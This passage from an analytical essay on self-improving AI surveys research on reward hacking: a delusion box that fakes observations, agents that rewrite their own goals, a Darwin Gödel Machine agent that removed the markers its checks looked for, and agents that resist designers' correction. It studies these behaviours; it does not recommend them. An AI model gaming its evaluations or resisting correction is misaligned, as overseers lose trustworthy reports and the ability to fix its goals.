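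A badly chosen utility is probably the greater danger. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an axiom adds 3 to the total reward whenever a certain input reads "11", whether or not the machine did something useful to produce that input. Schmidhuber also notes that some environments reward a machine for "becoming dumb". If the best strategy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

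The machine can change its utility function too, but only if it proves that the change is better according to the old one. It therefore wouldn't adopt a new goal just because that goal is easier to satisfy.

A machine that must prove each improvement before adopting it misses the improvements it can't prove. Moser and colleagues show that, in their setting, any gate that relies on a fixed, sound proof system misses infinitely many improvements. To prove that a new version is better, the system may first have to prove that the old one would run forever without giving an answer, and there is no general method for doing that. This is one reason the Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark tests instead, at the risk of false gains.

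### Agents that control their inputs or their goals

Whether a system would corrupt its own evaluation also depends on what it is trying to achieve. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined an agent with a "delusion box", a device that lets it replace what it observes with anything it likes. They compared four idealised agents: one that seeks reward, one that seeks a fixed goal, one that tries to predict its observations, and one that tries to learn as much as possible about its environment.

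The reward-seeking agent sets the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It assigns probability p to having such a box, and expects an average reward of r if it doesn't use the box. Using the box is worth more than p, and not using it is worth less than pr + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If r is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

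The goal-seeking agent also uses the box, to fake success, and the prediction-seeking agent uses it to make its observations predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent consistently avoids it, since it would learn nothing about the world from false observations. Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine's proofs would not stop an agent from using the box. If utility depends only on what the machine observes, a proof that using the box raises utility would be correct.

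*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a more encouraging result about agents that can change their own goals. In its example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its goal of winning with one that is always satisfied. Suppose the agent would win 60% of its games if it kept its original goal and 10% if it replaced that goal. The table shows how three kinds of agent would value each option.

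| Agent | How it judges the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, without foreseeing that its play will change | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, foreseeing that its play will change | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal, the ignorant agent is indifferent and may do so by accident, and the realistic agent has no reason to. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy will make only changes that are harmless by its original goal. The drawback, they note, is that it will also resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in that goal.

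The two papers are compatible, because Everitt and colleagues say their theorem does not cover an agent that changes its inputs. An agent whose goal is to receive a high reward signal can keep that goal and still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

A possible remedy is to define the agent's goal in terms of the world instead of its observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this approach but notes that it requires an accurate model of the world. An agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer could do serious harm while pursuing a sensible goal.

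These results suggest that in an improvement loop, a system that can revise its evaluator should judge each revision by the old evaluator or a protected one, as a realistic agent would. A hedonistic agent makes the mistake of judging a change by the evaluator that the change produces. But this rule would not have stopped node 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. That agent left the checking functions alone and removed the markers they looked for, which is closer to using a delusion box.

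### How much depends on the model?

The idealised agents most clearly support the argument from dispositions, because they behave differently when given the same opportunity. Real models differ too. Hu and colleagues found that some models copied a trick from earlier programs most of the time, while others hardly ever did. Srikanth and colleagues found less gaming in later agents in AIDE²'s lineage, although the grade never measured gaming and the language model stayed the same. If that fall was real, changes to a harness can affect a system's tendency to game.

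But GenProg gamed its tests without any disposition to cheat. A better disposition makes a system propose fewer exploits, but it does not change how the evaluation ranks an exploit once one is proposed.

The selection model shows roughly how much a better disposition helps. Suppose one AI model proposes an exploit once in 1,000 attempts and another once in 100,000. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one exploit is 63% for the first and 1% for the second. Over 100,000 attempts, the second's chance also reaches 63%. Making exploits a hundred times rarer therefore allows a search about a hundred times as long at the same risk. This is very useful for a loop that tries 99 rewrites, but less useful for one that tries millions of small edits.

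The loop can also change a model's disposition, as it did when training on majority votes collapsed. An honest model may not stay honest if the loop keeps rewarding something other than honesty.

### Possible, likely or unavoidable?

The theorems support the claim that gaming is always possible, but only for broad classes of systems. Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies when the set of policies is rich enough, and Moser and colleagues' applies when candidates can run without limit. Outside those conditions, a designer may be able to choose a score that rules gaming out, but has to show that it does.

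The claim that gaming is likely under long search is better supported, but it too holds only if exploits exist, the system can reach them, and they score higher than the honest improvements it finds. In the kernel experiments that led to SpecBench, by Zhao and colleagues, false gains became more common between 10 and 100 steps, as the selection model predicts. Where honest progress is easy, real improvements can win instead, as they did when Hu and colleagues passed programs from one agent to the next.

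Proof checkers are the best evidence that gaming is avoidable. If the aim is to prove a precisely stated theorem and the checker is correct, any proof it accepts achieves the aim. Even a system inclined to cheat can try millions of proofs, and run the checker itself, without producing a false gain.

The checker could still have a bug, or a theorem might not mean what its author intended. Moser and colleagues provide a version of their three main theorems for Lean, a proof checker. Lean can confirm that the theorems follow from the definitions, but not that the definition of an improvement fits a real coding agent. Most goals for self-improving systems are harder to state than a theorem, so it is much harder to make them match what their author intended.

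Games with fixed rules come almost as close. Eurisko's use of loopholes in Traveller was legitimate because the aim was to win under those rules. The chess agent's bug, by contrast, was in the software that connected the agent to the game, not in the rules of chess. In the Atari experiments, the game's own score was a good measure of how well a program played, and the false confidence came from tests the agents had written for themselves.
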